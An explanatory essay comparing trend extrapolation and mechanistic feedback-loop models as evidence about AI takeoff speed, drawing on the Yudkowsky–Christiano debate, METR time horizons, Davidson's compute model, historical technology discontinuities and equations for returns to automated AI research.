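# Trend extrapolation and mechanistic models as evidence about AI takeoff speed

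## What takeoff speed means and the two ways of forecasting it

Takeoff speed is how quickly artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Forecasters draw on two kinds of evidence. Trend extrapolation fits a curve to past measurements, such as test scores, and extends it into the future. A mechanistic model starts from causes, above all the possibility that AI systems will do the research that produces better AI systems, and is used to work out how those causes would interact. The two methods can give quite different forecasts from the same facts.

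Takeoff speed matters mostly because it affects how much warning people get. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a slow takeoff as a messy period of ordinary political and economic competition, in which people don't have to get everything right in advance. In a fast takeoff, the methods for keeping AI safe would have to be ready beforehand, with no chance to test them and fix what fails.

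### Measuring a takeoff

Measuring how long takeoff lasts requires a start point and an end point. The entry *AI Takeoff* on LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of the debate, defines takeoff as the time from AI reaching some threshold of capability, often "human-level", to AI being capable enough to control the fate of civilisation. A "soft" takeoff would last years or decades. AI systems already exceed people at some tasks while failing at others, so there is unlikely to be a single day when AI becomes "human-level".

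Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy uses more definite start and end points. Davidson measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find the necessary changes profitable and could make them within a year if they prioritised them. There must also be enough chips to run as many copies of the AI as the work requires. World output was around $100 trillion a year, and about half of that went to human labour, so the starting point corresponds to roughly $10 trillion a year of extra output. Davidson concedes that 20% is a fairly arbitrary choice, but a few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, could account for 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the world.

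Davidson's measure of takeoff starts well below human level and ends at about human-level AI. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines takeoff as the period from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson's median estimate for the first period is about three years, and his best guess for the second is less than a year. Two forecasters who answer "three years" and "under a year" may therefore hold the same view but be measuring different periods.

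Both of those clocks track what AI can do. The slide presentation *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguishes this "capabilities takeoff speed" from "impact takeoff speed", which concerns AI's effect on the world. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed the best-known measure of impact in 2018. In the wording that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later argued over, takeoff is slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in one year takes growth of 100%. The four-year doubling in a "slow" takeoff takes about 19% a year, which would still be the fastest economic change in history.

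### Fast and discontinuous

Suppose that world output doubles in four years, then in two, then in one. The economy grows eightfold in seven years without a sudden jump. This growth is superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. It counts as slow by Christiano's test, although almost anyone living through it would call it fast.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes fast progress from discontinuous progress. Progress is fast if it follows a steep enough curve. It is discontinuous only if it switches to a new mode of growth, which would appear as a sudden step in what AI can do or in how quickly it improves. The essay uses guns as an example of continuous progress. The arquebus had some advantages over the crossbow and some drawbacks, muskets and rifles followed, and improvement sped up greatly in the industrial revolution without any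 single leap. Progress in nuclear weapons was discontinuous because a fission chain reaction does not occur at all until many separate breakthroughs are in place, so no partly working bomb came first.

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, measures such a jump by how many years of progress at the past rate would have produced the same gain. If a score has been rising by ten points a year and a single system raises it by fifty, the discontinuity is five years. AI Impacts regards large jumps as very rare across all technologies and has found no convincing argument that AI will be an exception, though it treats the question as open. Someone who shares this view can still expect AI to go from human level to superintelligence in months, because continuity only requires that slightly weaker systems, with slightly weaker effects,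 come first.

### Where the dispute came from

The idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and who called the result an "intelligence explosion". In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson reasoned from the history of economic growth and expected many competing projects to share the gains. Yudkowsky reasoned from the mechanism. He argued that once an AI improves its own ability to make improvements, progress should either fizzle out or accelerate sharply, and that steady progress would require an unlikely coincidence. "Our present life is no good indicator of things to come," he wrote (quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*). In a 2018 essay, Christiano accepted that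 progress would be explosive once AI had passed human level, but expected weaker systems to have transformed the economy by then. When the two debated this in 2021, Yudkowsky replied that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the effect, and that he expected world output to stay on its usual path until the world ended abruptly.

### What forecasters measure

Neither side in 2008 had much data on AI itself. Forecasters now have several series to work with.

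The most basic is compute, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines as the processing power, hardware and computational capacity needed to develop and run AI systems. Researchers measure the compute used to train a model in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. One large training run that Davidson cites used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

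Better algorithms get more out of each operation. Effective compute takes this into account by multiplying physical compute by the quality of the software. Davidson's illustration is that one operation with the software of 2025 might be worth ten with the software of 2020, in which case a run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations in 2025 would count as 3 × 10²⁵ in 2020 terms. For the largest training run at any time, the Open Philanthropy report writes:

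effective compute = software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Because the three terms multiply, their growth rates add. Faster software progress can therefore mask a slowdown in spending, and vice versa.

Compute is an input to AI development. To measure the resulting capability, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a given probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The tasks come largely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Contractors with professional experience do most of them, and METR uses their times as the task lengths. An AI system then attempts every task several times. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses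 50%, or 80% for a stricter standard. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, the 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. That is human working time, and AI systems usually finish such tasks several times faster. GPT-5's chance of success also varied among tasks of similar length. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, and always failed on another third.

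Those tasks have since become too easy for the best models, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours on that set unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, draws on much longer and more open-ended work.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, is a broader measure. It combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into a single scale for comparing models over time (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*). Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. The overall score can hide differences between areas, since Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. Anthropic keeps an internal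 version of the index, called AECI.

Two further quantities concern the feedback from AI to AI research. Automation of AI research means AI systems doing the coding, experiment design and judgement that human researchers do, and it comes in degrees. Alexander's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* gives the example of a programming assistant that does 1% of the work of creating the next AI, followed by systems that do 2%, 5% or 50%, and eventually one that does all of it. By late 2026, AI had automated much more of the coding than of the judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

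Uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's output. It is easy to confuse with the speed-up of AI progress as a whole, which is much smaller. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR shows how far apart the two can be. Cotra works backwards from a finding in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's progress, measured on AECI, was about twice as fast over the preceding year as in the year before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning.

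Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more training compute. If they alone account for the doubling, algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than a factor of two, and Cotra allows for two to three. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Suppose the two matter equally, so that the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. If compute has grown no faster than its old trend, a pace two to three times faster requires four to nine times the labour. The faster pace also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times. An uplift of ten means that each researcher does ten days of work per calendar day, which is worth more than nine extra colleagues. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain. In informal reports, Anthropic's staff put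 their own uplift at about twelve.

### Extending a curve and modelling its causes

An epidemic shows the difference between the two methods. Suppose a town of 20,000 people records 100 new cases of a disease in one week, then 200, 400 and 800 in the next three. Anyone can extend the series to 1,600 and 3,200 without knowing what causes the disease, and the forecast will probably be good for the next week or two. By the eighth week, though, the running total would exceed the town's population.

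A model of how infection spreads avoids that mistake. If each patient infects two others while nearly everyone is susceptible, then once half the town is immune, each will infect only one, and the weekly count will stop rising. The model can also include changes that the counts don't yet show, such as the arrival of a more contagious strain. But it depends on estimates. Over ten rounds of unchecked spread, cases multiply by 1,024 if each patient infects two others, but by 58 if each infects one and a half on average.

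AI forecasts divide in the same way. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) extends a trend. In January 2026 the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, and horizons on software tasks had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. Two doublings would give twenty hours, so the trend implied somewhat less than that by the end of 2026. This calculation doesn't depend on why AI improves. A feedback-loop model does, because its equations describe how better AI raises the research effort that goes into the next AI. The mechanism in the epidemic flattens the curve, but this one could steepen it if the gains from extra effort exceed the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

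In practice, most current forecasts mix the two methods. Sarma and colleagues list compute-centric models and trend extrapolation separately, but they describe compute-centric models as projecting from trends in processing power and hardware investment. A forecaster may also start with METR's time-horizon curve, then adjust it upwards to account for automated research and downwards to account for a chip shortage.

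The Open Philanthropy report shows how much each ingredient contributes. Davidson guesses that training AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do 20% of them, though he considers anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible. He roughly calculates that human investment alone would raise effective compute about tenfold every two years, so takeoff would last eight years. A more careful simulation of the same investment gives about twelve years. The simulated takeoff falls to about five years when AI takes over a growing share of research and of the wider economy. Running the simulation many times over the plausible range of inputs gives a median of about three years, with a tenth of the runs under ten months and a tenth over twelve years.

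The dispute is more about whether trends or mechanisms should take priority when they conflict than about which to use. When a trend has held steady for six years, a forecaster has to decide whether that is evidence against the feedback loop or whether the loop was still too weak to have a visible effect.

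## The case for extrapolating measured trends

When a measured trend and a causal argument disagree, some forecasters trust the trend. Their position comes from Robin Hanson's side of the 2008 debate, and according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano now carries "the gradualist torch". These forecasters accept that progress could be very fast, but they expect it to be continuous enough for recent measurements to be the best guide to what comes next.

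### Many contributions add up smoothly

A new AI model combines improvements in chips, data, software and training methods, many of them small. Nobody can predict when a particular idea will arrive or how much it will help, but the combined effect is much easier to predict. Suppose a year's progress is the sum of *n* independent improvements, each with average size *m* and standard deviation *s*. The total averages *nm*, with a standard deviation of *s*√*n*, so its relative variation is *s*/(*m*√*n*). If *s* equals *m*, progress in a year that depends on one improvement is close to unpredictable, but progress in a year that depends on a hundred will fall within 10% of the average about two times in three.

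Trend extrapolation works only if no single contribution dominates. Christiano thinks this is usually true because "it generally takes a lot of stuff to make something valuable", as he told Yudkowsky in a discussion of the Wright brothers (Yudkowsky and Christiano). Yudkowsky understood him to mean that a few people could get far ahead in aviation only because the industry was tiny and the first aircraft had almost no commercial value.

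### Weak versions come first

Christiano's central argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) is that somebody will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, with economic growth and military capabilities almost as great, so people would pay for it. If a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and collect six months of enormous profits.

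On this account, many competitors have already made the easy improvements by the time the strongest systems arrive. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano used this to explain why the success of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, seemed so sudden. Individual programmers had set the previous records, and then a large laboratory entered the field. He still estimated that the jump was equal to only a few years of ordinary progress. He also estimated that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research in 2021, and he expected spending to reach trillions before AI became powerful enough to be decisive, which would make another such surprise unlikely (Yudkowsky and Christiano).

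Christiano therefore forecasts that AI will gradually become more useful in each field until its output matches that of people. After that, the time to takeoff depends on how long AI's usefulness takes to double, which he put at about a year rather than weeks. Suppose people contribute a steady 100 units of research a year while AI's contribution doubles annually from 10 to 20, 40, 80 and 160. The total goes from 110 to 120, 140, 180 and 260, so its annual growth rises from 9% to 44% even though AI's contribution grows at a constant rate.

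Human evolution is the obvious counterexample. Human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains, but chimpanzees have almost no technology. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, and a trait that nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky objects that this explains away the example without giving a positive reason to expect a smooth curve. Whatever evolution was selecting for, the human case shows that a small change in design can produce a very large gain in generality.

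He also doubts that investors will know where to look. The first aircraft and the first nuclear reactor both came from small corners of much larger fields, and total spending on transport or weapons would have given no warning of either. I think of this as the weakest point in Christiano's argument

Heavy overall spending on AI rules out surprises only if some of it funds the approach that turns out to matter.

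Christiano named two circumstances in which he would expect a break in the trend, both of which would be visible to outsiders. One is a jump in research spending from $100 billion to $1 trillion within a single year. The other is a long refusal to use AI in AI research, followed by a sudden change of mind.

### Feedback already in the trend

For decades, engineers have used computers to design new ones, and programmers have used software to write better software. Past growth rates therefore already include some of the effect of using tools to make better tools. If AI takes over research gradually, its contribution should also appear gradually in the measurements.

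Christiano argues that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. At some point AI will double the speed of the whole field. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If a system could go from ordinary ability to superintelligence in a day, a system built years earlier could have done it in a month and would have got there first.

Yudkowsky accepts that a mediocre stage will exist but sees no reason for it to last. A nuclear reaction dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 others on average and grows without limit if each produces 1.001, even though the two reactors are almost identical in design. The disagreement is about whether AI will spend years or days near that threshold. Past data can't settle this because they reflect feedback only at its past strength. The argument from tools is therefore a good reason to trust a trend for the next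 year, but a weaker reason to trust it through the full automation of research.

### Forecasts that can fail

Extrapolators also distrust causal models because they have so many adjustable parts. In Davidson's model, the plausible range for a single input, the extra effective compute needed for full automation, spans a factor of ten million. A modeller can therefore reconcile the same theory with very different outcomes. A fitted line, by contrast, gives a number for next quarter that anyone can check when the quarter arrives.

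Yudkowsky and Christiano used Codex, the coding model that OpenAI released in 2021, as a test case. Christiano suggested that its income might quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it advanced sharply in two and programmers everywhere adopted it. Christiano objected that someone who allows for both outcomes can't later count either as a success for his theory. They struggled to agree on a bet, partly because Yudkowsky was most confident about events that would come just before the end of the world.

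The extrapolator also has to choose which data series to use, where to start it and what kind of curve to fit. A forecast is testable only once those choices are fixed. Even then, accuracy over the next quarter is weak evidence of accuracy over the next decade, and only a record of past forecasts can show whether testable forecasts have been more accurate than others.

### Jumps in the history of technology

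If progress usually comes in small steps, large jumps should be rare in other technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looked for such jumps. The group gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, from sources that included friends, readers hoping for a bounty, and image searches for abrupt graphs (AI Impacts, *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*). It kept the cases for which it could find usable data, which left 38 trends in about 21 areas.

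They measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate, minus the years it actually took. In their example, a quantity that has been rising by two units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. At the previous rate that rise would have taken 100 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. They called a jump "robust" if it clearly departed from a well-established trend.

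| | Jumps of 10 years or more | Jumps of 100 years or more | Robust jumps of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Separate events behind them | 63 | 29 | 10 |

Nearly a third of the trends in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) had a large, robust jump. Grace called jumps more common than she had previously thought, "though still not that common". The researchers were looking for jumps, so they treat their figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Large, robust jumps made up only 1.4% of new data points but accounted for 14% of all progress.

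The 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Designers can push one feature a long way by sacrificing others, which is harder to do with overall usefulness. For example, the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, fired shells about 25 miles into the air when the previous record was around one mile, but it carried a small payload and could hit only targets the size of a city. This difference fits the idea that broad measures are smoother, although Grace notes that product features may also be easier to measure, which would make their jumps easier to detect.

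Progress was fairly smooth in the collection's AI cases. Between 1984 and 2018, the rating of the best chess program never jumped ten years ahead of its trend, though a point in 2008 stands out at four years ahead. AlexNet, the neural network that helped start the deep-learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, but AI Impacts had just two years of earlier results to compare it with.

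However, a jump in AI capability would have to be enormous to meet a ten-year threshold. If time horizons double 1.8 times a year, ten years of progress is 18 doublings, or a factor of about 260,000. An AI that could do five-hour tasks would have to jump to tasks that take a person more than six centuries of full-time work. The study is therefore better evidence against an unprecedented breakthrough than against a takeoff lasting months.

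Some of the jumps were also predictable from other trends. In 1957 the first intercontinental missile sharply cut the time needed to deliver a weapon across the Atlantic. Rockets had been improving faster than aircraft, but they didn't count towards the transatlantic record until they could cover the distance. Grace thinks someone who followed the speed of rockets could plausibly have seen the jump coming. The essay *description vs simulated prediction* distinguishes describing how technology progressed from asking what a forecaster could have predicted at the time. The second matters more for extrapolation, and the missile case suggests tracking the abilities that lead up to a threshold as well as the headline measure.

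### A line without an explanation

The main objection to extrapolation is that a fitted line doesn't explain why the trend should continue. Suppose a company's revenue has grown 300-fold in three years, to $30 billion. At that pace it would reach $9 trillion in three more years and $2.7 quadrillion in six. By then, a $100 trillion world economy growing 3% a year would have reached only about $119 trillion. Both lines may fit the past perfectly, but they can't both continue. To decide which trend will change, a forecaster has to reason about causes, such as customers, competitors and what the product can do.

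Extrapolators reply that a trend's long record is evidence of a stable cause, even if nobody can identify the cause. Suppose a trend with a stable cause has a 90% chance of staying on course in any year, and one that arose by coincidence has a 50% chance. After six years on course, the odds of a stable cause have risen by a factor of 1.8⁶, or about 34.

A trend is stronger evidence when it has continued through changes in the methods behind it. AI Impacts examined a measure of telecommunications progress, the amount of information a link can carry multiplied by the distance it covers. From 1840 to 2015 engineers moved from the telegraph to optical fibre, and the measure never jumped by as much as ten years' worth of progress. No single technology can explain this record, so the cause was more likely something that lasted throughout the period, such as steady demand and a growing supply of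 engineers.

This is a good answer to the objection that the trend is a coincidence. It is less help against the objection that the trend has a real cause which will stop operating under new conditions, because that objection fits the past data equally well. Engineers changed their tools many times between 1840 and 2015, but people did the research throughout, so the record can't show what happens when AI does it instead. This is the worry behind the Lucas critique.

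A trend that fits past data well can fail suddenly, as the growth of ships shows. From the seventeenth century onwards, the size of the Royal Navy's largest ships roughly followed a hyperbola that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern*, a civilian steamship launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbola. It failed commercially, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for some forty years.

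### Deciding when a trend has ended

Anyone extrapolating a trend needs a rule for telling a change in the trend from an unusual result. AI Impacts generally assumes that progress is linear or exponential unless the data clearly show otherwise, and reconsiders the fit with each new data point. A single jump does not change the growth rate it expects, but after two jumps in a row it starts a new, faster trend at the third point.

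Suppose the longest time horizon is eight hours in January and has been doubling every six months. The forecast for July is 16 hours, but a new model reaches 40. Under this rule the forecaster accepts the new level but keeps the old growth rate, and so predicts 80 hours for the following January. If the next result is 75 hours, the July jump was a one-off gain. If it is 200, the horizon has grown 25-fold in a year, doubling about every two and a half months, and the forecaster should switch to the faster trend.

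Two jumps in a row can still be misleading. The Pyramid of Djoser, built around 2650 BC, was 62.5 metres tall when the previous record was about 13 metres, and within roughly a century four more record-breaking pyramids had raised the record to 146.5 metres. Then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Slowdowns are even harder to recognise, because a series of records can't fall. A flat stretch may mean that progress has stopped, that the next advance is late, or that the test has become too easy to measure further progress, as happened with METR's older tasks.

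Waiting for a second jump also has a drawback. In the example, the forecaster spends six months expecting 80 hours when the true figure will be 200, and a takeoff that lasts a year would be half over by then. Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a single large jump should already raise a forecaster's estimate of how fast the next gains will come.

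## The case for reasoning from the mechanism of AI-driven research

A rule for spotting the end of a trend works only after the trend has ended. Forecasters who reason from causes hope to predict the end in advance, because they think the automation of AI research would cause it.

### Curves depend on who does the work

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recalls asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a chart of Moore's law, the doubling of computing power about every eighteen months. The chart extended the trend at the same rate until a $1,000 computer would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would be ingenious enough to keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thinks this reverses cause and effect. Engineers produce the doublings, so faster engineers should produce faster doublings. The pace would stay constant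 only if chips happened to become harder to improve at exactly the rate at which their designers became smarter.

Yudkowsky offers an equally naive calculation in the other direction. He supposes that the engineers run on the computers they design. The first doubling of speed takes 18 months, the next takes nine because the engineers now think twice as fast, the one after takes four and a half, and so on, so the speed becomes infinite after 36 months. He concludes only that progress should rise faster than the old trend, and doesn't believe the specific numbers.

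Robin Hanson objected that nobody has measured "difficulty" or "knowledge", whereas anyone can count transistors. He preferred to compare AI with earlier jumps in growth, namely animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and inferred that the next jump would bring a doubling time of a week to a month. Yudkowsky replies that everyone who uses this method picks a different comparison. Kurzweil picked Moore's law, and one online commentator picked past beliefs that a new world was coming, none of which came true. Causal models also conflict, but their supporters can at least check each one against a range of evidence. For example, exponentially more computing power has produced only steady gains in chess ratings, while Intel's exponentially growing investment produced exponentially faster chips. A good model of returns to research has to fit both results.

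The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, shows what a causal model can add to trend extrapolation. The team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in steps. After each step the neutron level rose and then settled, so extrapolation would have predicted that it would settle again. Before the last pull, Fermi announced that this time the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

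However, Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate the threshold in advance, and nobody can do that for AI research. Yudkowsky accepts this, describes his own predictions as vague and qualitative, and concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. His argument gives good reason to doubt that the old trend will continue, but much weaker reason to expect any particular new one.

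### Tasks with no trend to extend

A trend also needs a starting point. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) accepts that extrapolation often works better for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. He thinks it fails for tasks that AI can't yet do, which is where he expects most of the economic gains. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do, but it didn't include programming, mathematics or answering questions, so nobody could have used it to extrapolate progress in those areas.

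Erdil finds the same mistake in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started with the 20% of tasks that language models could affect and kept the 23% of those that would be worth automating, which left 4.6% of all tasks. He then assumed that AI would cut the cost of those tasks by about 15%. Erdil considers this calculation reasonable for slightly better versions of existing systems, but it leaves out every task that AI would learn to do during the decade.

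His alternative starts from the human brain, which proves that certain resources are enough for human-level thought. By his estimates, a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10²⁴ by the age of thirty, and the human genome is small enough to limit the brain's learning algorithm to under 100 megabytes. Developers already have the computing power and, for most tasks, the data, but they lack the algorithm. Evolution used at most 10⁴⁵ operations to find one. AI developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total when Erdil wrote, and he expected that to grow a thousandfold by 2030. If the number needed is equally likely to fall at any order of magnitude between the developers' total and evolution's, that growth gives them about a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by 2030. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be significantly higher than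 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

The thousandfold growth is itself an extrapolated trend, and the result depends heavily on spreading the probability evenly. The calculation also concerns only when human-level AI will arrive. Forecasting how fast progress would go after that requires a model of the feedback loop.

### The equation of the loop

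Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use an equation that economists apply to innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, *E* is research effort, and dA/dt is the speed at which software improves. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps at any one time. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52%, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

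Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

(1/A) × dA/dt = A^(−β) × E^λ

If research effort stays fixed, the growth rate falls as software improves. With β at 0.5, software that is four times better improves at half the rate. Human researchers have kept progress steady by adding effort. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, they need 78% more effort for each doubling of software quality.

Now suppose that AI does all of the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. Effort is then proportional to software quality, so *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*. Substituting this into the growth rate gives:

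(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β), where c = k^λ

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves; if it is smaller, growth slows down. The returns to research, *r*, are λ divided by β, so progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. In the example, each doubling of software quality supplies 100% more effort when only 78% more is needed to keep the pace steady, and the surplus makes the next doubling faster.

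Yudkowsky calls the underlying quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment. He calls the outcome a "fizzle" if the return is below one, a "combustion" if it is slightly above one, and an "explosion" if it is far above.

The equation includes the number of researchers but not how good they are. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by the research group Forethought, points out that efficiency growth alone produces an explosion of labour, because the AI becomes cheaper to run but no more intelligent. He treats the model as something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter. Yudkowsky expects those gains to matter more. He ranks better-designed minds above faster or larger ones, and extra copies last, because no number of chimpanzees can match one human's intellectual output.

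### Two worked cases

Take λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so that *r* is 1.2. The growth rate is proportional to A^0.1. Each time *A* doubles, growth becomes 2^0.1, or about 1.07, times as fast, so the next doubling takes about 93% as long. If the first doubling takes one unit of time, the total is:

1 + 0.933 + 0.933² + 0.933³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.933) ≈ 15

In the model, infinitely many doublings therefore take about 15 times as long as the first. If the first takes six months, the model reaches infinity after seven and a half years.

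If λ stays at 0.6 and β rises to 0.75, *r* is 0.8. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(−0.15), so each doubling takes about 11% longer than the one before, though software still improves without limit.

| Doublings of software quality | Total improvement | Time taken if *r* = 1.2 | Time taken if *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32-fold | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| 10 | about 1,000-fold | 7.5 | 17 |
| 20 | about 1 million-fold | 11 | 64 |
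| 30 | about 1 billion-fold | 13 | 197 |

*Times are multiples of the first doubling time.*

The two paths look similar at first. The accelerating path reaches five doublings in 4.4 units of time and the slowing path in 6.2, while steady exponential growth would take five. Noisy data might fit any of the three. Even in the accelerating loop, the growth rate rises slowly. It doubles only after software has improved a thousandfold, and reaches ten times its initial value only after an improvement of about ten billion times.

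### What replaces the infinity

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects software quality to become infinite. The claim is only that the accelerating curve might fit some important period of progress better than an exponential would, before progress stops following that curve.

Progress could hit a ceiling. Chan and colleagues note that *r* must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits. Ord lists several lower ceilings that an explosion might reach first. For example, the best possible neural network might fall far short of the best possible mind, and training data might lack information that no amount of thinking can replace. The height of the ceiling matters a great deal in the accelerating case above. If software can improve only a thousandfold on a given stock of chips, the loop will never more than double the pace of progress.

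A second limit is what Ord calls the "generation time", the time a developer needs to design, train and deploy each new system before it can contribute to the next. The derivation leaves this out because it treats improvement as continuous. If the generation time can't fall below a week, the loop can run at most 52 times in a year, and 52 finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. Yudkowsky's 36-month series requires the eleventh doubling of chip speed to take about 13 hours, which is far too little time for a factory to produce a new generation of chips.

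Growth can still be faster than exponential when each trip takes a fixed time, if the proportional gain per trip keeps rising. Ord thinks it quite plausible that each trip would instead multiply software quality by a similar amount. Growth would then start at the pace of human research, speed up as AI shortened the trips, settle into a much faster exponential once the trips could get no shorter, and level off at the ceiling. The growth rate would rise only during the change from human to machine research, so a forecaster who extended a curve fitted to those years would overshoot, even with the right mechanism.

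### Scarce compute for experiments

Researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes compute as well as labour. The derivation above leaves out the compute used for experiments. Whether this matters depends on how easily researchers can substitute labour for compute, for instance by planning experiments more carefully or learning more from smaller ones.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). A high value means plenty of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. At zero, the two work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries. Suppose labour and compute start out equally important, and the number of chips stays fixed while AI multiplies the supply of labour.

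| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research effort after 100 times more labour | Research effort after 1 million times more labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | about 250,000 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

At σ = 1, effort grows with the square root of labour. The condition for acceleration becomes λ/2 > β, so a loop with *r* = 1.2 behaves as if *r* were 0.6 and slows down. At σ = 0.5, effort can at most double, however many automated researchers are added. Any fixed σ below 1 also caps effort, so the loop eventually slows down.

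Better software could relax the constraint by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If experiments of a given size remain informative, a tenfold gain in efficiency allows ten times as many on the same chips. The number of experiments then grows with the number of researchers, and the original condition returns. But if researchers learn little from experiments smaller than 1% of the largest training run, chips that could support 100 useful experiments before the gain can still support only 100, because the largest run also becomes ten times bigger in effective compute. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed on which description is right. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might find better ways to do it.

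The chip stock could also grow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) include a second loop in which better AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data. They expect this loop to run more slowly than the software loop, so it would contribute less to a takeoff lasting months than to one lasting years.

### Tasks that resist automation

The same reasoning applies within research labour. If AI can write code and run experiments but can't choose which questions are worth asking, extra code adds little once people have more results than they can judge. The economist Charles Jones calls tasks that limit progress in this way "weak links", after the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link.

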